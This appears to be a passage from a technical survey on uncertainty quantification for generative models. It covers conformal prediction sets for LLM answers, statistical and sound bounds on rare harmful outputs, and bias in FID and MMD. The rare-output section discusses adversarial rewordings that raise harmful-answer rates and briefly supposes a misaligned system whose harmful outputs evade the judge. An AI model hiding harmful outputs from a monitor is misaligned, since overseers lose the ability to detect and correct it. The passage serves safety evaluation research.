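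In their implementation, GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims and scores each one, for example by how often the claim recurs in five further answers. People then label the claims in the calibration answers. For each calibration prompt, the analyst records the lowest threshold that deletes every unsupported claim. The $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these thresholds becomes the deletion threshold for new answers. The ranking proof also applies here, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every claim left in a new answer is supported.

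The experiments used 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's answers were free of unsupported claims, and deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised correctness by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by about the same amount. Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Average correctness stayed close to the target, but with only 25 calibration prompts, correctness varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

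This method can reach almost any target, because an empty answer contains no false claim. But it can make an answer correct by removing the part that addresses the question. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit $i$ and wrongly got $3i$. The filtered answer keeps correct steps for two of the powers but omits the total, which was all the question asked for.

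### Predicting how many samples a prompt needs

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) return to sets of answers but calibrate a single number. For each calibration prompt, they record the number of samples $K$ needed to get the first acceptable answer. They draw at most 25 samples and set $K = 26$ if none is acceptable.

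A predictor trained on separate prompts estimates the chance $\hat f(x)$ that one sample for prompt $x$ is acceptable. The toy formula then gives a first guess at the number of samples needed, $\hat q(x) = \lceil \ln \alpha / \ln(1-\hat f(x)) \rceil$. The score is the shortfall, $\max(0, K - \hat q(x))$. The method adds the conformal threshold for these shortfalls to the guess to get $\hat K(x)$, then draws $\hat K(x)$ samples and returns them all. The ranking proof gives $P(K \le \hat K(x)) \ge 1-\alpha$.

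Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the threshold for the shortfall is 2. A prompt with $\hat f = 0.5$ gets 4 + 2 = 6 samples. A prompt with $\hat f = 0.05$ would need 45 + 2 = 47, which is over the budget, so the method abstains. Formally, abstaining means returning the whole output space, which is certain to contain a correct answer but doesn't help the user find it.

### The lowest error that a budget allows

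Abstention is sometimes unavoidable. Shahrokhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved about 85% of problems in the MATH benchmark within 25 samples. Even a set of all 25 samples would therefore contain a correct answer for only about 85% of the problems.

The problem also shows up in the calibration scores. If 15 of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable answer and a method gives each of them an infinite score, only 84 scores are finite, so the 90th smallest is infinite, as it would be with ten or more such questions.

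A method can then meet a 10% error target only by sometimes returning the whole output space. How often it must do so depends on how well it identifies the 15% of questions for which its set would otherwise contain no correct answer. With perfect identification, it would need to return the whole space for 5% of all questions. If it did so for a randomly chosen share $a$ of questions, coverage would be $0.85 + 0.15a$, so $a$ would have to be at least a third.

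In the same experiments, the method of Quach and colleagues abstained on every MATH question until the permitted error reached 20%, and did not stop abstaining entirely until it reached 25%. One reason is that its rules for discarding answers sometimes discard correct ones. The regression method can abstain on some questions and not others. At a permitted error of about 10%, its better version gave a finite set with an acceptable answer for at least 45% of questions on MATH and two other benchmarks. This is an improvement, but abstentions account for much of the difference between 45% and the promised 90%.

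Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest achievable error in advance by dividing the number of calibration questions without an acceptable sample by $n+1$. Their rule for choosing a threshold actually requires adding one to that number before dividing, but the difference hardly matters with their 2,000 calibration questions per dataset. They tested five open models on six datasets with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically missed the target when the permitted error was below the estimated minimum, and was close to the target or better when the permitted error was above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns.

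Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, shows how far short of the target a method can fall if it never returns the whole output space. For each question, a model wrote five clarified or reworded versions and answered each ten times, and the program grouped the 50 answers by meaning. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a target of 90% were:

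| Dataset | Questions with a right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average number of meanings in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

On every dataset except AmbigInst, coverage equals its ceiling, which is the share of questions with a right answer among the samples, so selecting more of the samples would not have helped. A small set can still miss the right answer, because a model that repeats the same mistake 50 times also produces a small set. On SimpleQA, the sets held fewer than two meanings on average and missed the right answer to 63% of the questions. The ceiling rises slowly with model size within this family. Pooled over the datasets, it was 61% for Qwen3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-32B.

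### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Whether to keep sampling or give up depends on the missing mass, which is the total probability of the semantic classes not yet sampled. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this quantity. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives an answer in class $j$. After $t$ independent samples, the expected missing mass is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^t$.

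The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is $N_1/t$, where $N_1$ is the number of classes seen exactly once. It works because class $j$ appears exactly once with probability $t\,p_j(1-p_j)^{t-1}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{t}\right] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{t-1},$$

which is the expected missing mass after $t-1$ samples. Similarly, the number $N_2$ of classes seen exactly twice shows how fast the missing mass is falling. One more sample should reduce it by about $2N_2/t^2$.

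Suppose 20 answers about the capital of Scotland include "Edinburgh" 14 times, "Glasgow" and "Dundee" twice each, and "Aberdeen" and "Stirling" once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/20 = 0.1, and another sample should lower it by about 0.01. Noorani and colleagues stop sampling once this expected decrease is small. They set the cut-off so that the average number of samples meets a budget.

The method also adds a label, "Everything Else", for all answers that have not come up. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The label therefore enters a set only when the threshold is so high that sampled answers alone cannot reach the target, and it goes first to the prompts with the most missing mass. Calibration then proceeds as in split conformal prediction. Noorani and colleagues compared their method with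 that of Quach and colleagues, to which they added the same label, at the same average number of samples:

| Task | Method | Target | Coverage | Sets with "Everything Else" | Coverage of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | Quach and colleagues | 60% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| Geometric shapes | Noorani and colleagues | 60% | 61% | 7% | 58% |
| School mathematics | Quach and colleagues | 95% | 93% | 70% | 77% |
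| School mathematics | Noorani and colleagues | 95% | 95% | 16% | 94% |
| Dates | Quach and colleagues | 70% | 68% | 32% | 53% |
| Dates | Noorani and colleagues | 70% | 71% | 25% | 61% |

A set with the label always counts as covering the answer. The last column, derived approximately from the previous two, excludes those sets and is closer to what a user cares about. The new method does better on all three tasks, but on dates the coverage of its sets without the label is still 9 percentage points below the nominal 70%.

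*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that may decline to answer. Some earlier guarantees bound the probability that a system answers and is wrong. If a system answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, that probability is only 10%, even though an answer it gives is as likely to be wrong as right. The paper instead targets the probability that the system is correct given that it answers.

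A more basic limitation is that the missing mass, like the interval for "Edinburgh", describes the output distribution and not the truth. If all 20 answers about the capital of Australia are "Sydney", no answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero even though the correct answer, "Canberra", has not appeared. The coverage theorem still holds, because calibration uses the true answers. But the proof that the method uses its label as sparingly as possible assumes that the model samples from the true distribution of answers.

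Azizi tested how well the Good-Turing estimate identifies questions whose right answer is absent from the samples. When given one question with the answer absent and one with it present, the estimate ranked them correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that Azizi trained was correct 78% of the time. With a 90% target, the Good-Turing rule abstained on 88% of questions and the trained detector on 46%. These results are much less favourable to the Good-Turing estimate than those of Noorani and colleagues, but the models and questions were different, and each paper reported that its own method performed best. The estimate of missing mass probably helps when a model's errors are scattered and fails when the model is consistently wrong.

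### Coverage at every prompt

A user with one question would prefer a guarantee for that question to one that holds on average over all questions. No method can give an exact guarantee for each question, under every possible distribution of the data, and still return informative sets. Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another in 2014.

To see why, take a prompt $x$ that makes up a share $p$ of the population, and two worlds that differ only in the correct answer to $x$. Unless $x$ is among the $n$ calibration prompts, which has probability at most $np$, the data are the same in both worlds and so is the set. If the guarantee holds in every world, the set for $x$ must therefore contain each possible answer with probability at least $1-\alpha-np$. For a one-in-a-million prompt, 99 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$, each possible answer,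 however absurd, must be in the set almost 90% of the time.

One way around this is to seek a guarantee only for each of a few groups of prompts, such as medicine and law. Calibrating separately in each group gives the usual guarantee within it. Azizi forms the groups with a classifier that predicts, from the question alone, whether the model's samples will include the right answer. If the classifier is wrong for a share $\rho$ of the questions it marks as answerable, coverage among those questions is between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$.

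In 78 evaluations with a 90% target, average coverage was 74% among the questions marked as answerable and 65% overall. Azizi points out that these are different populations, so the higher figure does not mean that the sets improved. The classifier mostly found easier questions and was not very good at that. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts, 19 of 20 evaluations still failed a check on coverage.

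The other way is to make an assumption. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, train a second generative model to predict the distribution of the conformal score at each prompt. They draw $m$ simulated scores for a new prompt and use their 90th percentile as the threshold for that prompt. Except with a small probability, coverage at that prompt then differs from 90% by at most $\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the simulation error and $\tau$ is the distance between the true and the learned score distributions.

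More draws make $\varepsilon$ small. With 1,000 draws, the chance that the simulation error exceeds 0.05 is below 1.4%. Reducing $\tau$ is harder, because it goes to zero only if the second model learns the right distribution as the data grow. The impossibility result still applies, so no check can confirm this at a single rare prompt without assumptions. Tian and Shen use an additional validation set to correct the remaining error, but that correction is again an average over prompts.

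### The judge and the population behind the guarantee

All these theorems take the definition of an acceptable answer as given. For X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues required an automatic labeller to assign the same 14 labels to the generated report and to a radiologist's. For news summaries, they required a certain overlap in wording with a human summary, but a summary with one wrong name could easily meet that requirement. Li and colleagues used a similarity score between sentences, and a looser cut-off changed both the coverage and the lowest achievable error. An evaluator can therefore make a target reachable by loosening the definition of an acceptable answer.

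If $\eta$ is the probability that the judge approves a set containing no truly acceptable answer, true coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\eta$. Estimating $\eta$ requires a better judge. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, but they counted subjective claims as supported. Azizi rechecked answers that the automatic matching had rejected but not all those it had accepted, so mistakes that inflate coverage may remain.

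The theorems also require the new prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, if the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60% after calibration, coverage falls from 90% to 70%. If the analyst knows how the frequency of each kind of prompt has changed, weighting the calibration scores to match restores the guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes this as the standard approach to a known shift. If the shift is unknown, the analyst can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new prompt. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) mentions such a variant but still judges that conformal methods for generated text are limited to narrow kinds of output.

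Exchangeability can fail even if users never change. Dobriban assumes that the calibration prompts were not used in training. If the model has memorised the answers to these prompts, their scores will be too low, and so will the threshold for new prompts.

### Large sets and vague answers

Li and colleagues and Mohri and Hashimoto disagree about whether a set of answers is more useful than a single answer with some claims deleted. Li and colleagues argue that deleting claims can leave an answer too vague to help. They also argue that a set has no downside for the user, who can always take its highest-scoring answer. But a user who takes only that answer loses the guarantee, which covers the set as a whole. Li and colleagues cite research in which prediction sets helped people make decisions, but they did not test their own sets on users.

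The value of a set depends mostly on how easily someone can check its members. A programmer with a good test suite can run ten candidate programs and keep one that passes, so a 90% chance that the set contains a working program is useful. A patient with five possible diagnoses cannot do this, and neither can a reader with three dates for the same battle. A shortened text may be better for them, provided that it still answers the question. The coverage theorem does not guarantee that either output is useful, because an empty answer counts as correct and the whole output space counts as a valid set. Coverage is therefore informative only when reported with the size of the sets, the share of claims deleted and the rate of abstention.

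## Bounds on rare outputs: what can be said when a bad output has not been seen

A prediction set that fails on one prompt in ten may still be useful. Other failures, such as leaking a private address, must be far rarer, and a test of ordinary size may contain no examples of them. When a test shows none, the analyst wants to know how high the true rate could be.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose each output is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of $n$ outputs are then clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

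$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero.

| Clean samples | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
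| 10,000 | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |

The sizes 313 and 520 come from two standard collections of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest suite that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed. A model that produces a bad output once in 1,000 times would more often than not produce none in a test on either collection.

If none of 10,000 sampled outputs is bad, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad outputs is about 300 per million uses. This bound applies only if prompts in use follow the same distribution as the tested prompts. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A single bad output among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 474 per million.

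The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on ordinary software, calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure on 99% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, testing the rest takes 1% as many runs.

### One prompt, the average prompt and the share of risky prompts

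Let $r(x)$ be the probability of a bad output at the prompt $x$. Ten thousand calls with that prompt and no bad output bound $r(x)$ at 0.03% but give no information about other prompts. If the analyst instead draws 10,000 prompts from a distribution $\pi$, makes one call with each, and sees no bad output, the same bound applies to the average, $\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$.

An average risk of 0.03% could mean that every prompt has a risk of 0.03%, or that 0.03% of prompts always produce a bad output and the rest never do. A developer may therefore want to bound the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A bound on the average also bounds this share, because a share $s$ of prompts with risk above $\tau$ contributes at least $s\tau$ to the average. If the average is at most 0.03% and $\tau$ = 10%, the share is at most 0.3%. A bound on the share gives a much weaker bound on the average.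 If at most 0.3% of prompts have a risk above 10%, the average could still be just over 10%, because all the other prompts could have a risk of exactly 10%.

Sampling each prompt only a few times can miss harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also warns against relying on three or fewer samples per prompt. Even if all three samples are harmless, the upper bound on the prompt's rate of harmful outputs is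 still 63%, as the table shows.

### Bounds that do not depend on luck

An analyst who can read a model's token probabilities can find some bad outputs by searching instead of sampling. The product rule gives the exact probability of each text, so the probabilities of the different bad texts found add up to a lower bound on $r(x)$. This bound is sound, meaning that it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. The search can use any rule of thumb, since a poor one only makes the bound lower.

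Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, tested this idea on three small open models. They gave the search and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, at temperature 1 and with each token drawn from the ten most likely, sampling found no bad output and gave a two-sided 95% interval from 0 to 0.052. That upper limit corresponds to only about 70 answers. The search gave a lower bound of 0.0000004, which shows that the risk is above zero but leaves a range of five orders of magnitude. Because the upper limit still comes from sampling, the search can prove that a model sometimes fails but not that it is safe.

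Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, obtain a certain upper bound as well by keeping track of the probability that the search has not yet resolved. Their program, BEAVER, repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the network once to get every possible next token. A judge labels each finished answer acceptable or bad. If $B$ is the total probability of the bad answers found and $U$ that of everything unresolved, then

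$$B \le r(x) \le B + U.$$

In the paper's toy example, a model answers a request with a computer command, and commands that delete files count as bad. After eight runs of the network, acceptable answers have a total probability of 0.58, bad ones have 0.09, and the remaining 0.33 is unresolved. The probability of a bad answer is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order resolves all texts above a chosen probability with fewer runs. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every method has to extend the same set of probable beginnings.

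### From single prompts to a population

BEAVER's bounds hold for one prompt at a time. To reach a population, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks and classified each prompt. They called a prompt risky if its bad outputs had a total probability above 10%, safe if they did not, and open if the bounds fell on both sides of 10%. The number of risky prompts among the 300 then gives a Clopper-Pearson interval. The results for Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models tested, were:

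| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | 95% interval for the share certified risky | 95% range for the true share of risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 153 | 147 | 0 | 45–57% | 45–57% |
| Insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 | 29–40% | 29–86% |
| Toxic language | 54 | 142 | 104 | 14–23% | 14–58% |

The fifth column gives the paper's interval for the share of prompts that the program can certify as risky. The interval's lower end is also a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but its upper end is not an upper bound, because some open prompts may be risky. The upper limits in the last column are therefore calculated as if every open prompt were risky. The two columns' upper limits differ greatly for code and toxic language.

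These statements combine a bound that holds with certainty at each prompt with a statistical bound over prompts. The population is a list of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts per task, which the researchers built by combining 32 to 50 requests with many adversarial instructions. The guarantee covers only prompts drawn from that list, so it does not extend to new kinds of request.

The method is also far from certifying that bad outputs are rare. A 10% threshold is high. For Qwen3-4B on toxic language, the unresolved probability averaged 22 percentage points even though the answers had at most 32 tokens, and longer answers leave more texts to resolve.

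On toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method while running the network less often. However, the sampling method also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct texts it drew. An analyst who accepts 95% confidence needs far fewer samples. For example, 10 bad answers in 20 independent samples are overwhelming evidence that the risk exceeds 10%.

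### Estimating a probability too small to observe

Importance sampling avoids waiting for rare outputs by drawing from another distribution $q$, under which they are common, and correcting for the change. If $h(Y)$ is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise,

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\left[\frac{\hat p(Y \mid x)}{q(Y \mid x)}\, h(Y)\right].$$

Suppose half of the outputs from $q$ are bad, and each bad output is 5,000 times less likely under the real model than under $q$. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred samples can be enough. Angell and colleagues used altered versions of each model as $q$ and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling.

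Their check is weak for the rarest outputs. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per prompt, so a reference value of 1 in 10,000 comes from a single bad output and has a 95% interval from about 3 to 560 in a million. The comparison also left out prompts with no bad output among the 10,000, so it does not directly confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling is correct on average, but if $q$ rarely produces some kind of bad output that the real model does produce, most runs will give too low an estimate.

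The same technique can concentrate on failure-prone prompts instead of outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 observed errors for that precision, which would take 10 million to 100 million samples. Among models with accuracy above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

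When outputs can be bad to different degrees, an analyst can also approach a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this for excessively long answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The analyst finds the length that answers to, say, 10% of prompts exceed, generates more prompts from that group, finds the length that answers to 10% of those exceed, and so on. Four such stages reach an event with probability $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and describe the results as reference measurements, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

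### Extrapolating from the tail

Extrapolation makes it possible to estimate risks at prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with an estimate of $r(x)$ for each of several hundred prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the risk that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest risks, after transforming each to $-\log(-\log r)$, and extends the line to larger $n$. This is equivalent to assuming that, for large $n$,

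$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. Testing ten times as many prompts has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from $-6$ to $-4$, and the formula applies the same factor at each further tenfold step. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a risk above $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a risk above 1.7%.

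The straight line is an extra assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that the transformed risks belong to the Gumbel family. They also assume that the tested prompts are far enough into the tail and that future prompts come from the same distribution. If one prompt in 50,000 triggers a bad output by a different mechanism, the ten highest risks among 1,000 ordinary prompts may give no indication of it.

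Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute, rather than the total probability of harmful answers. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method gives no interval around its forecasts, so it has no stated coverage. It can warn that bad outputs may appear in a larger set of prompts even when a test found none, but it cannot replace an upper bound.

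Another option is to extrapolate from other models. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant, measure the rate of bad outputs in blends where it is high enough to observe, and extend the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the rate was roughly linear in the blending proportion, but they acknowledge that this pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. The method needs up to 30 times fewer sampled outputs to distinguish prompts with at least one bad output in 100,000 from prompts with none, but a method can rank prompts well even if its estimated rates are wrong.

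### Mislabelled outputs, adversaries and dependent samples

All of these methods count only what the judge labels as bad. If the judge catches a share $s$ of truly bad outputs, a clean record bounds $s \cdot p$, and the bound on $p$ becomes about $3/(ns)$. With 10,000 samples, the bound rises from 300 in a million to 375 if the judge catches 80% of bad outputs, and to 600 if it catches half. Measuring $s$ requires examples of the model's bad outputs, which a clean test does not supply. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful outputs that the judge cannot detect. A sound bound also depends on how outputs are labeled as bad. In most of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, an output counted as bad if it contained a term from a short list, so even a refusal that used the term would count.

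Adversaries pose a more serious problem, because they look for the worst prompt instead of drawing one at random. Even if the average risk is below 0.03%, a few prompts could always produce a bad output. Small changes in wording can greatly increase the risk. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request with probability about $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and to the riskiest of 25 rewordings with probability 0.15%. At that rate, someone who sent the rewording 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

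Including known attacks in the prompt distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, gives a valid bound for those attacks. An attacker who adapts to the model can use prompts outside that distribution, and a larger sample from it does not help. With a finite list of prompts, one can at least bound the rate of bad outputs for every prompt at once. For 10,000 prompts, this takes about four times as many clean samples per prompt as bounding a single one. The bounds still do not cover prompts that are not on the list.

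When samples are dependent, their total number is too large to use as $n$ in the bound $3/n$. Suppose an analyst draws 100 prompts, makes 100 calls with each and sees no bad output. Treating these as 10,000 independent samples gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the average risk. But if 2% of prompts always produce a bad output and the rest never do, the average risk is 2%, and the analyst's 100 prompts will include none of the bad ones with probability 13%. It is safer to count only the 100 independent prompts, which gives a bound of 3%.

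The choice of unit can matter even in a small study. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on a procedure for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives 54 cases, also with no false admissions, and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

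Rates of zero published by developers often need similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can simply replace $n$ in the formula. A reported rate of 0% with no denominator is even less informative, because it may be a small positive rate rounded down.

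## Confidence intervals for the distance between a model and real data

A clean test can bound the rate of bad outputs, but a model that never produces a bad output may still imitate its data poorly. For example, an image generator might draw only landscapes when half of the real photographs show people. To measure such failures, an analyst compares the model's output distribution $\hat P$ with the target distribution $P$, from which the real data come. A repetition means collecting new real data and, for most methods, generating new outputs from the same fixed model.

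The position paper *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) states that no known work quantifies confidence in the measured closeness of a model's distribution to the data distribution. This overlooks tests, dating back to 2015, of which of two models is closer to the data. But confidence intervals for the distance between a single model and the data are indeed rare.

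### The Fréchet Inception Distance and its bias

The standard measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The analyst passes each image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns it into a list of $d = 2{,}048$ numbers called features. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $A$, and those of the generated images have mean $\nu$ and covariance matrix $B$, then

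$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu-\nu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(A + B - 2\,(A^{1/2} B A^{1/2})^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID is better, but an FID of zero does not mean that the distributions are the same. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, so the FID between them is zero. *FLD+* (2024) gives another example using a mixture of four normal distributions.

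The usual FID estimate puts the sample means and covariances into the formula. Errors in them make the estimate too high on average, because the formula squares the errors and they cannot cancel. Suppose a model is perfect, the true distribution of the real features is known, and there is one standard normal feature. With $n$ generated images, the error in the mean adds $1/n$ to the estimated FID on average, and the error in the standard deviation adds about $1/(2n)$. With $d$ independent features of this kind, there are roughly $d^2/2$ covariances to estimate, and the estimated FID averages about $d^2/(4n)$. For 2,048 features and 50,000 images, that average is about 21, although the true FID is 0. Real Inception features vary much less than standard normal ones, so their bias is smaller.

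Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for normally distributed features the bias can be of order $d^2/n$, while the random variation is much smaller. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, the true FID was 5. Over 50 repetitions the usual estimate averaged 37.86, with a standard deviation of 0.014. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate would have been very narrow and missed the true value every time.

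Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that FID's bias depends on the model, so it does not cancel when two models are compared. The worse model can get the better score even when both generate the same number of images. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, had already constructed examples of such reversals and proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

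Extrapolation can still remove most of the bias. With $n$ images, the bias is roughly $a/n$ for some unknown constant $a$, so estimates at two sample sizes are enough to cancel it. If 10,000 images give an FID of 9 and another 20,000 give 7, the extrapolated value is $2 \times 7 - 9 = 5$. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method, due to Chong and Forsyth, on seven image generators. The true distances are unknown, so they used reference values computed from 300,000 images each. With 50,000 images, the usual estimate was off by 0.63 on average, the extrapolation by 0.14, and a new estimator by 0.08. But the new estimator needs a large sample, and with 10,000 images it was off by about 100.

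These results also suggest that the bias rarely reverses a ranking of generators like these seven when the sample sizes are equal and the FIDs differ by more than a few tenths. The error of the usual estimate varied little across the generators, with a standard deviation of 0.03 at 50,000 images and 0.13 at 10,000. Chong and Forsyth concluded that all comparisons using FID as usually computed are unreliable, which seems too strong for such cases. Their conclusion is right for FIDs computed from different numbers of images, since the average error at 10,000 was 3.6.

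Researchers sometimes report a bootstrap interval with an FID. They resample the generated images with replacement, recompute the FID, and repeat. In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), one model had an FID of 5.86 and a 95% bootstrap interval from 6.03 to 6.22, which does not contain the estimate. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the images and repeats others, which adds to the bias already in the estimate. The bootstrap average was 0.28 above the estimate. If the estimate is too high by a similar amount, the true FID is near 5.6, still further from the interval.

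*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) uses resamples of 15,823 images so that each contains about 10,000 different ones. The resulting FIDs are comparable with others computed from 10,000 images, but they share the same bias. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) points out that such intervals cover only the noise in estimating the FID of one trained generator. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining from another random start typically changes the FID by about 1.3%.

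### Maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this bias. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two outputs are. Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be independent real outputs and $X$ and $X'$ independent generated ones. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,\hat P) = \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Averaging the kernel over pairs of different outputs gives an unbiased estimate. Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is this quantity computed on Inception features with the kernel $(1 + x^\top y/d)^3$.

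The kernel determines which differences between distributions affect MMD². With $k(x,y) = x^\top y$, MMD² is the squared distance between the means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean. With KID's cubic kernel, differences in variance and correlation also affect MMD², but noise in a finite sample can hide them. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) measured this by taking two samples of real music, audio or images, altering the features of one in a known way, and running a permutation test at the 5% level.

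With 780 items per sample, KID's kernel and a Gaussian kernel with a common default width both detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs. The researchers then rotated the features about their mean, which changes the correlations but not the mean or the total variance. Each kernel detected the rotation in at most 4 of 20 runs, although it moved the distribution at least as far as the shift did. When the features were shrunk uniformly towards their mean, the Gaussian kernel detected the change in every run and KID's kernel in at most 6 of 20. With 10,000 images per sample, the Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in every run and KID's kernel in 2 of 10.

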